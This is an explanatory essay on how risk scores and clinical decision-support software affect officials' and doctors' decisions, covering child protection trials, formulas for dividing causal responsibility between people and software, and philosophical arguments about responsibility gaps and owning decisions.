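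The teams' notes suggest how they chose better. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think that teams with the score could consider what had changed in the family instead of having to piece together its history. For example, a team that sees a high score might ask whether the caller is describing a new danger or something an investigator checked last month. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

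Word counts are indirect evidence of what people attended to, and any number on the screen might have reminded teams to think about family history. The trial also found no clear effect of showing the score on repeat referrals or removals. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and the difference largely disappeared when they could see it. These results on race are tentative because only about 170 of the children were Black.

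Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the teams had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that no child would have been worse off without an investigation that the team ordered but this rule would have ruled out. Even so, following the rule was not clearly better than letting teams use the score freely, and it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

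They also doubt that a high-risk default like Allegheny's would have helped much. When teams didn't see the score, children in the referrals they closed despite a score of 20 later suffered far more harm than average. When teams did see it, children in such closed referrals did only slightly worse than average. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, credit the default with much of the narrowing of the racial gap. The way each county makes decisions could explain this difference. In Colorado, a team discusses each family, which may already even out individual habits. In Allegheny, one screener and one supervisor usually handle a referral, and the racial gap varied widely between screeners before the tool arrived.

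### What the scores predict

An agency and a court decide whether to remove a child, so a tool that predicts removals partly predicts what officials will do. One screener told Cheng and colleagues that the county's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Others said that children enter foster care for reasons besides abuse, such as a teenager's conflict with a parent.

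A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let h be the chance that a child is in serious danger, r the chance that officials remove a child who is, and f the chance that they remove a child who is not. The chance of removal is then

h × r + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose the children in two families each have a 10% chance of being in danger. Officials see the first family often, so they have a 60% chance of noticing real danger and removing the children, and a 5% chance of removing them by mistake if there is no danger. The overall chance of removal is 10.5%. Officials rarely see the second family, so those chances are 30% and 1%, and the overall chance is 3.9%. A perfectly accurate prediction of removals would rate the first family as almost three times as risky, though the children are equally safe.

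Poor families are more likely to be in the first position. WITF's *computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021) quotes the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, a leading critic of the tool, who argues that the county has plenty of data on people who use public programmes but none on parents who get drug treatment, counselling or financial support privately. Screeners made the same complaint to Cheng and colleagues.

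The county replied that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits lowered the score compared with similar families who did not receive them. Since late 2018 the tool has not used benefit records. But as one supervisor noted, other records associated with poverty, such as those of public mental health care, can still raise a score. The county also in effect conceded part of the critics' argument by dropping one of the tool's original predictions, whether somebody would report the family again, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Feuding ex-partners, for instance, can report each other repeatedly without any child being in danger.

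The county also argues for the tool by comparing it with earlier practice. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, staff used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and close one in four of the highest-risk ones. But the tool defines those risk levels, so the comparison assumes that its ranking is right. Claims about accuracy have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff using it, if being right means predicting removals and repeat referrals. But the screeners said they were judging whether the child was safe now.

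Hospital records provide a better test, because child protection officials don't produce them. Child Welfare Monitor describes a 2020 study in which the tool's developers calculated scores for 83,311 older referrals and compared them with the children's hospital visits for injuries. Children with higher scores had more of these visits. In the Colorado trial, higher scores also went with more harm among children whose scores the teams could not see, across racial and income groups. The scores therefore contain information about danger, but it is unclear whether a score of 17 means the same danger for a family that relies on public clinics as for one that pays privately.

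Families have little chance to correct a score. It does not leave the screening office, and in Colorado a family whose referral is closed often never learns that somebody reported it. A parent who cannot see the score can't object that it rests on an outdated or mistaken record. The county keeps the score from investigators so that it won't influence them, but that is no reason to keep it from parents. (Whether they have a right to an explanation is a legal question that depends on the rules for public agencies.)

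Allegheny County's review describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers were mostly negative about risk-scoring tools. They feared more surveillance and wanted affected families to have a say. The county's Department of Human Services replies that many of these concerns do not appear justified and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. But the review also reports that screeners did not know which data went into a score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out, and some felt pressure to agree with the score.

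### Why the results look better than those of trials with planted errors

Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by about 14 points in Qazi's trial, whereas the child protection studies mostly report benefits. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Trials with planted errors can't measure the net effect of having a tool. The Colorado trial compared teams that had a tool, which made its usual mistakes, with teams that had none. Nobody has counted how often the teams with the tool made a mistake by following its score.

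There are also reasons to expect less over-reliance in this work. Screeners hear the caller, and the Colorado teams knew the new allegation, which the score did not include, so they had their own evidence to weigh against it. The physicians had only a written case, and the chatbot's answers were about that same case. A score also comes without an argument, whereas fluent reasoning can persuade people of a wrong diagnosis. A hotline call takes 25 to 35 minutes, and at least one other person then reviews the screener's work.

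The errors differed too. Allegheny's fault mostly shifted scores a little, and the correct data were a few clicks away. Qazi's planted errors were serious and affected half of one group's recommendations. If the screeners had received seriously wrong scores in half of their cases, the results might have been much worse, but testing this on real families would be unethical.

A written medical case also has a right answer, so researchers can score each decision. In child protection, they have to infer the quality of decisions from later removals or hospital visits, and neither measures how a needless investigation affects a family. The Colorado teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but the trial can't show whether investigations that found nothing became easier or harder on the people involved.

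Finally, this evidence comes from very few places. Eiermann, in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, warns that most research on how risk scores change officials' decisions covers a single jurisdiction, and that it is largely uncertain whether the findings apply elsewhere. The agencies that researchers can study may also be unusually careful, since an agency that kept its tool's failure quiet would not appear in these studies. Allegheny County allowed outsiders to publish an analysis of its tool's failure, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such permission as uncommon.

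## Measuring how much of an outcome each party caused

The child protection studies compare decisions staff made with and without a risk score. They can't show how much the score and the staff each contributed to a given decision. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring this kind of causal responsibility, which can give completely different results for the same decision. One measures how well the software's output predicts what the team does, another how close each party came to being decisive, and another whether a mistake would have happened without the software.

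### Predicting the team from the software

Douer and Meyer start from a record of many decisions and consider how well an outsider could predict them from the software's output alone. If the outsider can predict nearly all of them, the team contributes little of its own. If the output doesn't help the outsider at all, the team's decisions must come from something other than the output.

To turn this into a number, they use entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. For an action X whose possible values have probabilities p,

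H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p.

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. An action that a team takes in 22% of cases has 0.76 bits, less than the coin, because anyone who always guesses "no" will usually be right. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y. With X as the team's action and Y as the system's output, the human share is

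H(X|Y) / H(X).

Suppose a system flags 20% of cases, and a team with full authority to override it acts on 90% of the flagged cases and 5% of the others. The team acts on 22% of all cases, so H(X) is 0.760 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits for a flagged case and 0.286 for an unflagged one, which gives H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323. The team's share is 0.323/0.760, or about 0.42. If the team has the same authority but follows the system more closely, acting on 99% of flagged cases and 0.5% of the others, its share is 0.052/0.726, or about 0.07.

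(H(X|Y) also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the pair. The preprint in which Douer and Meyer report their experiments has a misprint here and subtracts H(X) instead. Anyone who copied that version would get 0.37 for the first team.)

| How the team behaves | Acts on flagged cases | Acts on other cases | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system loosely | 90% | 5% | 0.42 |
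| Follows it closely | 99% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| Picks 22% of cases by lot | 22% | 22% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The last two rows show that the score measures only how poorly the system's output predicts the team's actions. A team that draws lots gets the highest possible score because the output does not help predict what the team will do. A team that overrides every recommendation gets zero because its actions are perfectly predictable from the output. A team that acts on every case has no score, since H(X) is then zero and the formula divides by it.

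The 1,000 patients from the earlier sepsis example give a more realistic comparison, and they show that a high share is not a sign of good judgement. The clinician with the best criteria treated 90% of the flagged patients and about 6% of the others, so her share is 0.43. A colleague who treated the same number of patients in each group but chose them at random would also have a share of 0.43. But he would treat about 146 of the 200 septic patients, compared with her 173, and he would treat 115 people needlessly, compared with her 88. If a missed case again counts as four points and a needless treatment as one, his error score would be about 329, well above the 240 he would get by obeying every alert.

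A person can also have a low share without deferring to the software. A radiologist who reads every scan carefully and happens to agree with the software 99% of the time will have a very low share, even though she might have made nearly all the same decisions with the software switched off. This is because the formula counts only what is unique to the human towards her share, and counts everything the two have in common towards the software's. A record of the judgements she made before seeing the software's output would show whether she was deferring to it.

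The formula also treats the system's output as if the team had no part in it. In Los Angeles, a centre that invited everyone on HEALER's list would have a share of zero, even though its staff had supplied much of the information behind the list. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) instead credits the person with the information that their instructions share with the AI-written text. Its formula divides this shared information by all the information in the text. When people and software build a plan together over several rounds, neither way of crediting shared information is obviously right.

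### What theory predicts and what students did

Researchers can also calculate the person's share from theory. Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to do this for a perfectly rational person. In their main example, her share falls below 20% once the system's d′, a measure of how well it tells cases apart, is more than double hers. If the two are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, since a poor system gives her little reason to change her mind.

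The predicted share is the same whether the person must approve each action or only has the chance to veto it. This is accurate for someone who never misses a warning, but staff on a busy ward miss some, and a share calculated from their actual decisions would reflect the difference between approval and veto.

Douer and Meyer compared the theory with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments, with 60 and 30 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items shown as rectangles on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers could change the overlap to make defective items easier or harder to identify. A classification system also showed its verdict on each item as a red or green light. Each student completed 100 trials with each of two systems. Afterwards the students answered questions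 about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low accuracy | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High accuracy | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low accuracy | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High accuracy | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | High accuracy | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | High accuracy, very quick to show red | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

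Across the six rows, the correlation between theoretical and measured share is 0.98, and between measured share and felt contribution it is 0.94. These correlations are high, but they show only that the numbers rise and fall together, not that they match. Students who were poor judges and had an accurate system should in theory have had a share of 12%, but their measured share was 43% to 46%. They overrated their own judgment, and their larger share made the decisions worse. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the light.

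In the last row, the system caught 99.6% of the defective items but also showed red for 65% of the good ones. A developer who worries about missed cases far more than the users do could easily build such a system. The students correctly relied on it much less.

The students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If the same is true of caseworkers, one who tells an inquiry that she "really decided" may mostly be expressing her opinion of the software. But most of the students were studying engineering, the task was simple, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that few caseworkers ever get.

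### Measuring one past decision

All these shares are averages over many decisions, but an inquiry usually concerns one. No one can calculate the entropy of a single flag and a single action. For such cases, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures.

The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. Let s be the probability of illness judging by the software's output alone, h the probability judging by the person's own evidence alone, and b the probability after combining the two correctly. The person's share is

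D(b, s) / [D(b, s) + D(b, h)],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that rule each other out. The further the combined estimate lies from what the software alone would suggest, the larger the person's share.

The second measure is how reasonable the action was. It is

e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where U is the average value of an action, given b. The best action scores 1, and much worse ones score almost 0.

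In a hospital version of their abstract example, one in five patients has sepsis, and the software flags 69% of patients who have it and 7% of those who don't. The software flags a patient, but a nurse examines her, finds strong signs that she doesn't have sepsis, and overrides the alert. The patient turns out to have sepsis.

The probability of sepsis was 72% based on the software alone, 1% based on the nurse's examination alone, and 8% based on both. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the nurse supplied about 79% of the information. Suppose a correct decision gains 10 points, a needless treatment loses 10 and a missed case loses 20. On average, overriding the software then gains 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 points, and treating the patient loses 8.4. The patient did have sepsis, as 8% of such patients do, but the override still scores 1 for reasonableness, and following the software would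 have scored almost 0.

The example helps correct for hindsight, but the scores are less reliable than they look. The 79% describes how a perfect reasoner would have combined the evidence. A nurse who always ignores alerts would get the same score if she saw the same signs. After the event, somebody must also put a number on what she saw, and by then knowing the outcome may have changed her memory of it.

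The reasonableness score also has a mathematical weakness, because it depends on the units. Dividing all the points by 100 leaves the override better by the same proportion, but it shrinks the gap between the two actions from 16 points to 0.16 and raises the score for obeying the alert to 0.85. An expert witness could make the same action look absurd or quite sensible by choosing the scale.

### How close each party came to being decisive

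The second approach suits single events better, because it needs no averages. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, an article that first appeared in 2004, begin with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the victory. They therefore count how many other things would have had to be different before a party's action became decisive. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

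1/(k + 1).

If a vote passes 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it passes 11–0, five others would have had to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. A party has a degree of 0 if its action could not have mattered under any such change.

Suppose three doctors decide by majority vote whether to operate. A software agent recommends the operation, all three vote for it, and the operation injures the patient. If one doctor had voted no, the operation would still have gone ahead by 2 votes to 1. A second doctor would also have had to vote no to stop it, so each doctor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the vote had been 2–1, the two in favour would each have had a degree of 1 and the dissenter 0. If the hospital's rule gave every doctor a veto, all three would have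 a degree of 1.

The agent has no vote, so its degree depends on what the doctors would have done without its recommendation.

| Doctors who would have voted for the operation anyway | Agent's degree | Each doctor's degree |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1/2 |

The minutes would be the same in every row, recording that the agent recommended the operation and the doctors approved it 3–0. Only a record of how the doctors leaned before they saw the recommendation could show which row describes what happened.

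The degrees in the first row add up to 2.5 rather than 1, so a court could not use them as they stand to divide compensation. The degrees also fall as more people agree. Each member of a unanimous panel of five has a degree of 1/3, and a hospital could lower every doctor's degree by adding two colleagues who approve everything.

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was. In their example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

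Take one of the three doctors. Before the vote, she thinks the operation has a 10% chance of injuring the patient. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that both colleagues will vote for it, a 30% chance that one will, and a 10% chance that neither will. In those three situations, her own vote in favour would have a degree of responsibility for an injury of 1/2, 1 and 0. Her degree of blame is

0.1 × (0.6 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.06.

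Suppose that the patient's file contained a scan, which she didn't open, that put the risk at 50%. Her degree of blame is 0.30 if judged by what she should have known, and 0.5 if judged by what she knows afterwards, that the operation injured the patient and that everyone voted for it. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used each of these standpoints, as well as what the person knew at the time. The formula works with all three, so the choice between 0.06 and 0.5 needs a separate justification. For the agent, the calculation makes sense only if it is applied to the people who built or bought it, using what their tests had shown.

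Chockler and Halpern acknowledge other limits, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. If a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another leaves 100, the basic formula gives both people the same degree of responsibility, because the collapse needed both loads. They propose weights to deal with this. The result also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it, a simple model gives each child a degree of 1/2. A model that includes which rock arrived first can give its thrower 1 and the other child 0. Chockler and Halpern also note that in American law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink because somebody else also caused the injury.

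The Shapley value, from game theory, at least produces shares that add up to 1. A party's share is the fraction of all the orders in which the parties could join where its arrival secures the outcome. If none of the three doctors would have voted for the operation without the agent's recommendation, the operation requires that recommendation and votes from any two doctors. The agent's share is then 1/2 and each doctor's is 1/6.

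Psychologists have used the idea of decisiveness to model how ordinary people judge causal responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) based their model in *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals* partly on Chockler and Halpern's definition. They also warn that judging who caused something does not automatically mean judging who is to blame.

### What would have happened without the software

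Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to the Shapley value because parties who contribute more to a task can end up with more of the blame, which seems unfair in a joint effort. Their own approach compares a decision process that uses AI with one that relies on people alone. The blameworthiness of introducing the AI is

max{0, P(error with the AI) − P(error without it)},

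and an organisation may discount this if the AI saves time or money.

One approach classifies a particular mistake as inevitable if a person working alone would also have made it, and as avoidable if not. The analysis also covers whether the AI passed the case to a person. This part depends on what each party should have done, because it rests on the assumption that a responsible AI always considers whether asking a person might help.

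They tried this on 5,863 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia. The AI estimated the probability of pneumonia for each image. It decided alone if the estimate was above an upper limit or below a lower one, and otherwise flagged the image for the doctor. A stronger image classifier stood in for the doctor, and a weaker one served as the AI.

| Would the "doctor" alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the image? | Errors | Who is responsible, on their rule |
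|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The doctor is responsible for only two of the 158 errors. Qi and colleagues assign the 83 in the middle row, more than half of the total, to the AI and the designers on the moral assumption that the AI should have asked the doctor. The doctor would have got those images wrong too, so flagging them would have changed nothing. If responsibility covered only the errors that flagging would have prevented, the AI and the designers would be responsible for just 73. In practice, "the AI" has to mean some person or organisation, such as the developer who trained it or the hospital that set the two limits.

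It is harder to tell from these results how much using the AI raised the overall probability of error. Qi and colleagues report that the F1-score fell from 0.896 to 0.831 and treat the drop as the degree of blameworthiness. F1 combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of pneumonia cases that the system finds. It is a sensible measure of accuracy, but their formula requires the increase in the probability of error, which a fall in F1 doesn't measure. The 73 avoidable errors don't give that increase either, because one would have to subtract the number of images that the AI got right and the doctor would have got wrong, which the results don't include.

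The most serious gap concerns automation bias. The stand-in for the doctor was an image classifier, which isn't influenced by the AI's opinion. A real doctor who receives a flagged image may see the AI's tentative opinion and follow it into an error she would not have made alone. The definition counts that error as avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designers of the flagging, even though the AI flagged the image as it should have. The rule leaves out the doctor, who made the decision, and whoever chose to show her the AI's opinion before she had formed her own.

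To use this method, a hospital would also need to know what its doctors would have decided without the AI. It could have them read a random sample of images unaided, including some that the AI would normally handle alone. That would give a fair estimate of how many errors are avoidable, but it wouldn't show whether an error on a particular image outside the sample was avoidable.

### Treatment over several days

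Most treatment involves a series of decisions, and Qi and colleagues leave open how to deal with these. If an AI suggests a drug on Monday, the patient's condition on Tuesday partly reflects that drug, and the clinician's next choice depends on that condition. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) describes a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that reaches the patient through the clinician's later choices, in sepsis treatment where an AI suggests each step and a clinician can override it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the whole effect of one action among the clinician, the AI and the changes in the patient's condition, using the Shapley value to determine the clinician's and the AI's shares.

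A designer can also use degrees of responsibility before anything has happened. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends these degrees to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, agents weigh a shorter journey against a penalty for being responsible for a collision.

Methods for measuring how much of an outcome each party caused need a causal model of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same case with another drug, but with a real patient, nobody can observe what the other drug would have done. The division of responsibility therefore depends on how accurately the model estimates that unobserved outcome.

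### What the numbers can decide

The information measure is most useful for checking how an organisation describes its own decision-making. If a hospital says its clinicians make the decisions, but their measured share is 0.07, somebody should find out why. The clinicians may be good and the software may agree with them, or they may have stopped checking its recommendations. A sample of judgements made without the software would show which. The estimate needs plenty of data, because in 1,000 cases the team with a share of 0.07 departs from the system only six times, so a few unusual cases could change the figure a lot.

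Making the share a target would be a mistake, because staff who had to reach 0.4 could do so by overriding the system at random, which would harm patients. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person adds something only if she has information or skills that the system lacks. A hospital that wants its nurses to contribute should therefore give them time to examine patients.

Degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding weak points in a procedure. If a single party has a degree of 1 for a possible injury, its mistake alone is enough to let the injury happen, and the hospital may want a second safeguard. But adding a reviewer who always agrees protects no one, even though it lowers the first party's degree when the panel decides by majority.

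The analyst has to decide who should count as a party when drawing up the model, because none of the measures can determine this. If the only variables are the agent's list and the staff's invitations, no score will reflect the developers' decision to maximise the number of people who hear a message. Adding that decision may give the developers a degree of 1, and adding the manager who bought the software may do the same for the manager.

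Even after the parties have been identified, they may all get the same score. In the altered Henderson case, the alert, the protocol, the charge nurse's order and the nurse's obedience were all necessary for the infusion, so each has a degree of 1. The nurse, who was acting under a direct order, gets the same score as the people who wrote the protocol in advance.

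## When a person can fairly be blamed for following advice

Most people would not blame the obedient nurse and the people who wrote the sepsis protocol equally, even though the formulas give them the same score. Blame depends on control and knowledge, the two usual conditions of moral responsibility, and on whether the person was at fault.

### Two doctors and one recommendation

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) states the two conditions strictly, holding that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a diabetes system that makes a good test case. The system reads a patient's electronic record and may recommend insulin, but the doctor can't see how it reached the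 recommendation.

Suppose the patient lives alone and often skips meals, which makes insulin risky. His doctor accepts the software's recommendation, and he collapses from low blood sugar. She controlled the decision, because the software only advised her. She is at fault if she had time to ask about his meals, because she knew insulin can cause low blood sugar in someone who hasn't eaten, and one question would have told her that he often skipped them. Not knowing how the software weighed his record doesn't excuse her, because she didn't need that information to find out about the meals.

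Suppose instead that the recommendation was wrong because the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the doctor didn't know this, as in an example from Lawton and colleagues. She could not have learned it by questioning the patient. She still had control over the decision but lacked the knowledge, so any blame should go to whoever knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it, or should have tested for it. If the hospital had sent her a warning and she had deleted it unread, she would be responsible for her ignorance, and it would excuse her much less.

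Practitioners can also have less control than they appear to. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI in Africa, argues that they need the ability to judge a recommendation's relevance and limits as well as the technical authority to reject it. Without that ability, the paper warns, human oversight will remain formally in place but become less effective. A doctor who has four minutes per patient and whose manager queries every override has little opportunity to use the authority to refuse.

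A second doctor rejects the same recommendation and keeps the patient on tablets. Over the next few years, high blood sugar damages his eyes. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, that a physician can't accept or reject such advice without taking a position on how accurate the software is in this kind of case, how her own reliability compares, and how much weight its output therefore deserves. A doctor who goes with her instinct may feel safer from blame because she used her own judgement, but she has still taken a position on all three, even if she didn't think about them.

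If the patient told her that his hands shake too much for injections, rejecting the advice was reasonable, because she had important information that the software lacked. If she rejected it only because she distrusts computers, and the software has a better record than she does with patients like him, she can fairly be blamed for the damage to his eyes.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) think that a person must have access to the reasons behind an opaque system's output before we can hold them responsible for the decision. Without those reasons, a doctor who disagrees with the software can't tell whether it has a fact wrong, such as counting tablets that the patient stopped taking, or has the facts right but gives less weight than she does to the risk of low blood sugar. Mishra argues that explanations aren't necessary, and that a doctor could instead rely on the software's accuracy in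 the narrowest group of similar patients for which anyone has measured it.

An explanation or a track record would help the doctor judge the advice. If the hospital provides neither, she has to guess, and the hospital can hardly blame her if she is wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In both versions of the insulin case somebody could have known better. Matthias, who worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy, argued that with some machines nobody could. He begins with the ordinary rule. The operator answers for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Somebody who burns down his house while using a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Learning machines break this rule, according to Matthias, for five reasons:

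1. Programmers who train a neural network, instead of writing instructions line by line, can't inspect what it has learned. They lose control over the finished product.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, and programmers can't predict those surroundings.
3. A machine that has to adapt must keep learning while in use, so it will make mistakes while in use.
4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them, or would cost too much to watch.
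5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work.

The first four premises imply that some machines will do harm that nobody had enough control to prevent, and that blaming anyone for that harm would be unjust. This problem is called the responsibility gap. The fifth premise rules out avoiding it by giving up the machines.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to miss almost no cancers, which means it raises more false alarms. A false alarm can cause a healthy person great distress and expense. Matthias still thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, because making the less dangerous error the more likely one was the best anybody could do.

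For most decision support, the fourth premise is doubtful. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the trivial solution and rejects it only because the program is meant for places without experts. A hospital that shows recommendations to its doctors has experts. His argument therefore applies to decision support mainly when the doctor cannot properly check a recommendation because she lacks time or independent evidence. The third premise also fails for an alert whose settings stay fixed after installation.

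The lung cancer example has a different weakness. The makers couldn't know which healthy people would get a false alarm, but they knew that some would. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors and so don't settle who is responsible. Yet we often blame people for taking a risk without good reason, even if they couldn't know who would get hurt. A company that accepted many more false alarms to save a week of testing would deserve blame from every patient it frightened. The makers in the example aren't to blame, because they had a good reason for the risk, and ordinary morality already accepts that justified risks sometimes cause harm.

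### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Giubilini (2025) applies this reply to medicine in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. People who use AI cause its results, and if the system is opaque, they should consider that when deciding whether to use it, a point Giubilini credits to Köhler and colleagues. Human judgement is often opaque too. Doctors can't see their own unconscious biases, but we still hold them responsible for their diagnoses.

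The reply works best when the person who chose the system also uses it. In a hospital, a manager may have bought the software, and the nurse has to use it or find another job. The manager's choice gives us a reason to question the manager, but little reason to question the nurse. Sometimes nobody chose the system. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) observes that general-purpose chatbots can come to guide treatment as working habits gradually change, without anyone deliberately deciding to deploy them.

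A doctor might also defend herself by saying that the software diagnoses better than she does. Suppose 1,000 patients have skin cancer. Working alone, she would miss 100 of them. The software misses 60, including 40 whom she would also have missed. If she always follows it, 60 patients whose cancer she would have missed are diagnosed correctly, but 20 whose cancer she would have caught are not. This policy is clearly better than relying on her alone, but those 20 can still ask why she didn't look for herself as well.

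Lang and colleagues, whose argument Giubilini discusses, say that using the more accurate tool doesn't prove that a doctor has met her duty of care, because the standard may be too low. Giubilini answers that anyone who sees a gap here has to say which duty has not been met. It might be a duty to guarantee a minimum level of accuracy, or to spend more time on each diagnosis. A health service that allows five minutes per patient would then be more at fault than the doctor who works within that limit.

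In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener separates blame from answerability, the duty to give an account of what one did to those it harmed. The argument relies on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and how careful he was. Kiener thinks anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it is answerable in this way, whether or not they were at fault.

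Kiener borrows a principle from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do something we had a reason to do, that reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

By this test the doctor owes the 20 patients an account, and the engineers who built the software and the people who tested it may owe them one too. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees about the driver. In his view people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident did not reflect the driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right, the conclusion is limited because, as Giubilini points out, "no gap" is true only if a doctor's responsibility means owing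 an explanation. There may still be nobody who deserves blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. Roughly, there is a gap in culpability when nobody deserves blame, in moral accountability when people can't explain their conduct to those it affects, in public accountability when officials can't explain theirs to the public, and in active responsibility when people don't take their duties seriously beforehand. A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. For example, a hospital could publish its software's error rates and still have nurses who can't tell a patient why they gave her fluids.

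### Whose judgement the decision expresses

Even when a recommendation is correct and does no harm, the person who accepts it may not have made the decision in a full sense. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who values diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. Her software ranks the candidates, but she doesn't know how it weighs experience against education or what it does with the company's commitment to gender balance. If she hires the person at the top of the list, the decision rests on value judgements she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, because we can't attribute those judgements to her.

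Unlike automation bias, this problem would remain if the software never made a mistake. It would remain even if the software's values happened to match Susan's, because she would agree with it only by coincidence.

Zeiser mentions software trained on physicians' past decisions about breast cancer, which estimates how likely they would be to choose each treatment for a new patient. A score of 70% for surgery means that other doctors would probably choose surgery, but it doesn't include their reasons. They may have cared more about survival than about side effects, or their hospital may have had a long waiting list for radiotherapy. A doctor who follows the score can't tell the patient which of these considerations she has acted on.

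Developers could explain the software's values so that users can endorse them, let users adjust the values, or have the software supply only facts. Zeiser sees limits to each remedy. A heat map shows which part of an image affected the result, but not whether it should have. Users can adjust only the values that somebody has turned into settings. Supplying only facts doesn't remove values, because a label such as "potentially cancerous" depends on how the developers chose and sorted their data and on what they counted as fair.

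Doctors also rely on scientific studies full of other people's judgements, and nobody thinks this stops their decisions from being their own. Zeiser accepts the comparison up to a point, but notes that the choices behind machine learning are often informal and hard to inspect. Ownership of a decision is therefore a matter of degree, and some decisions need less of it than others.

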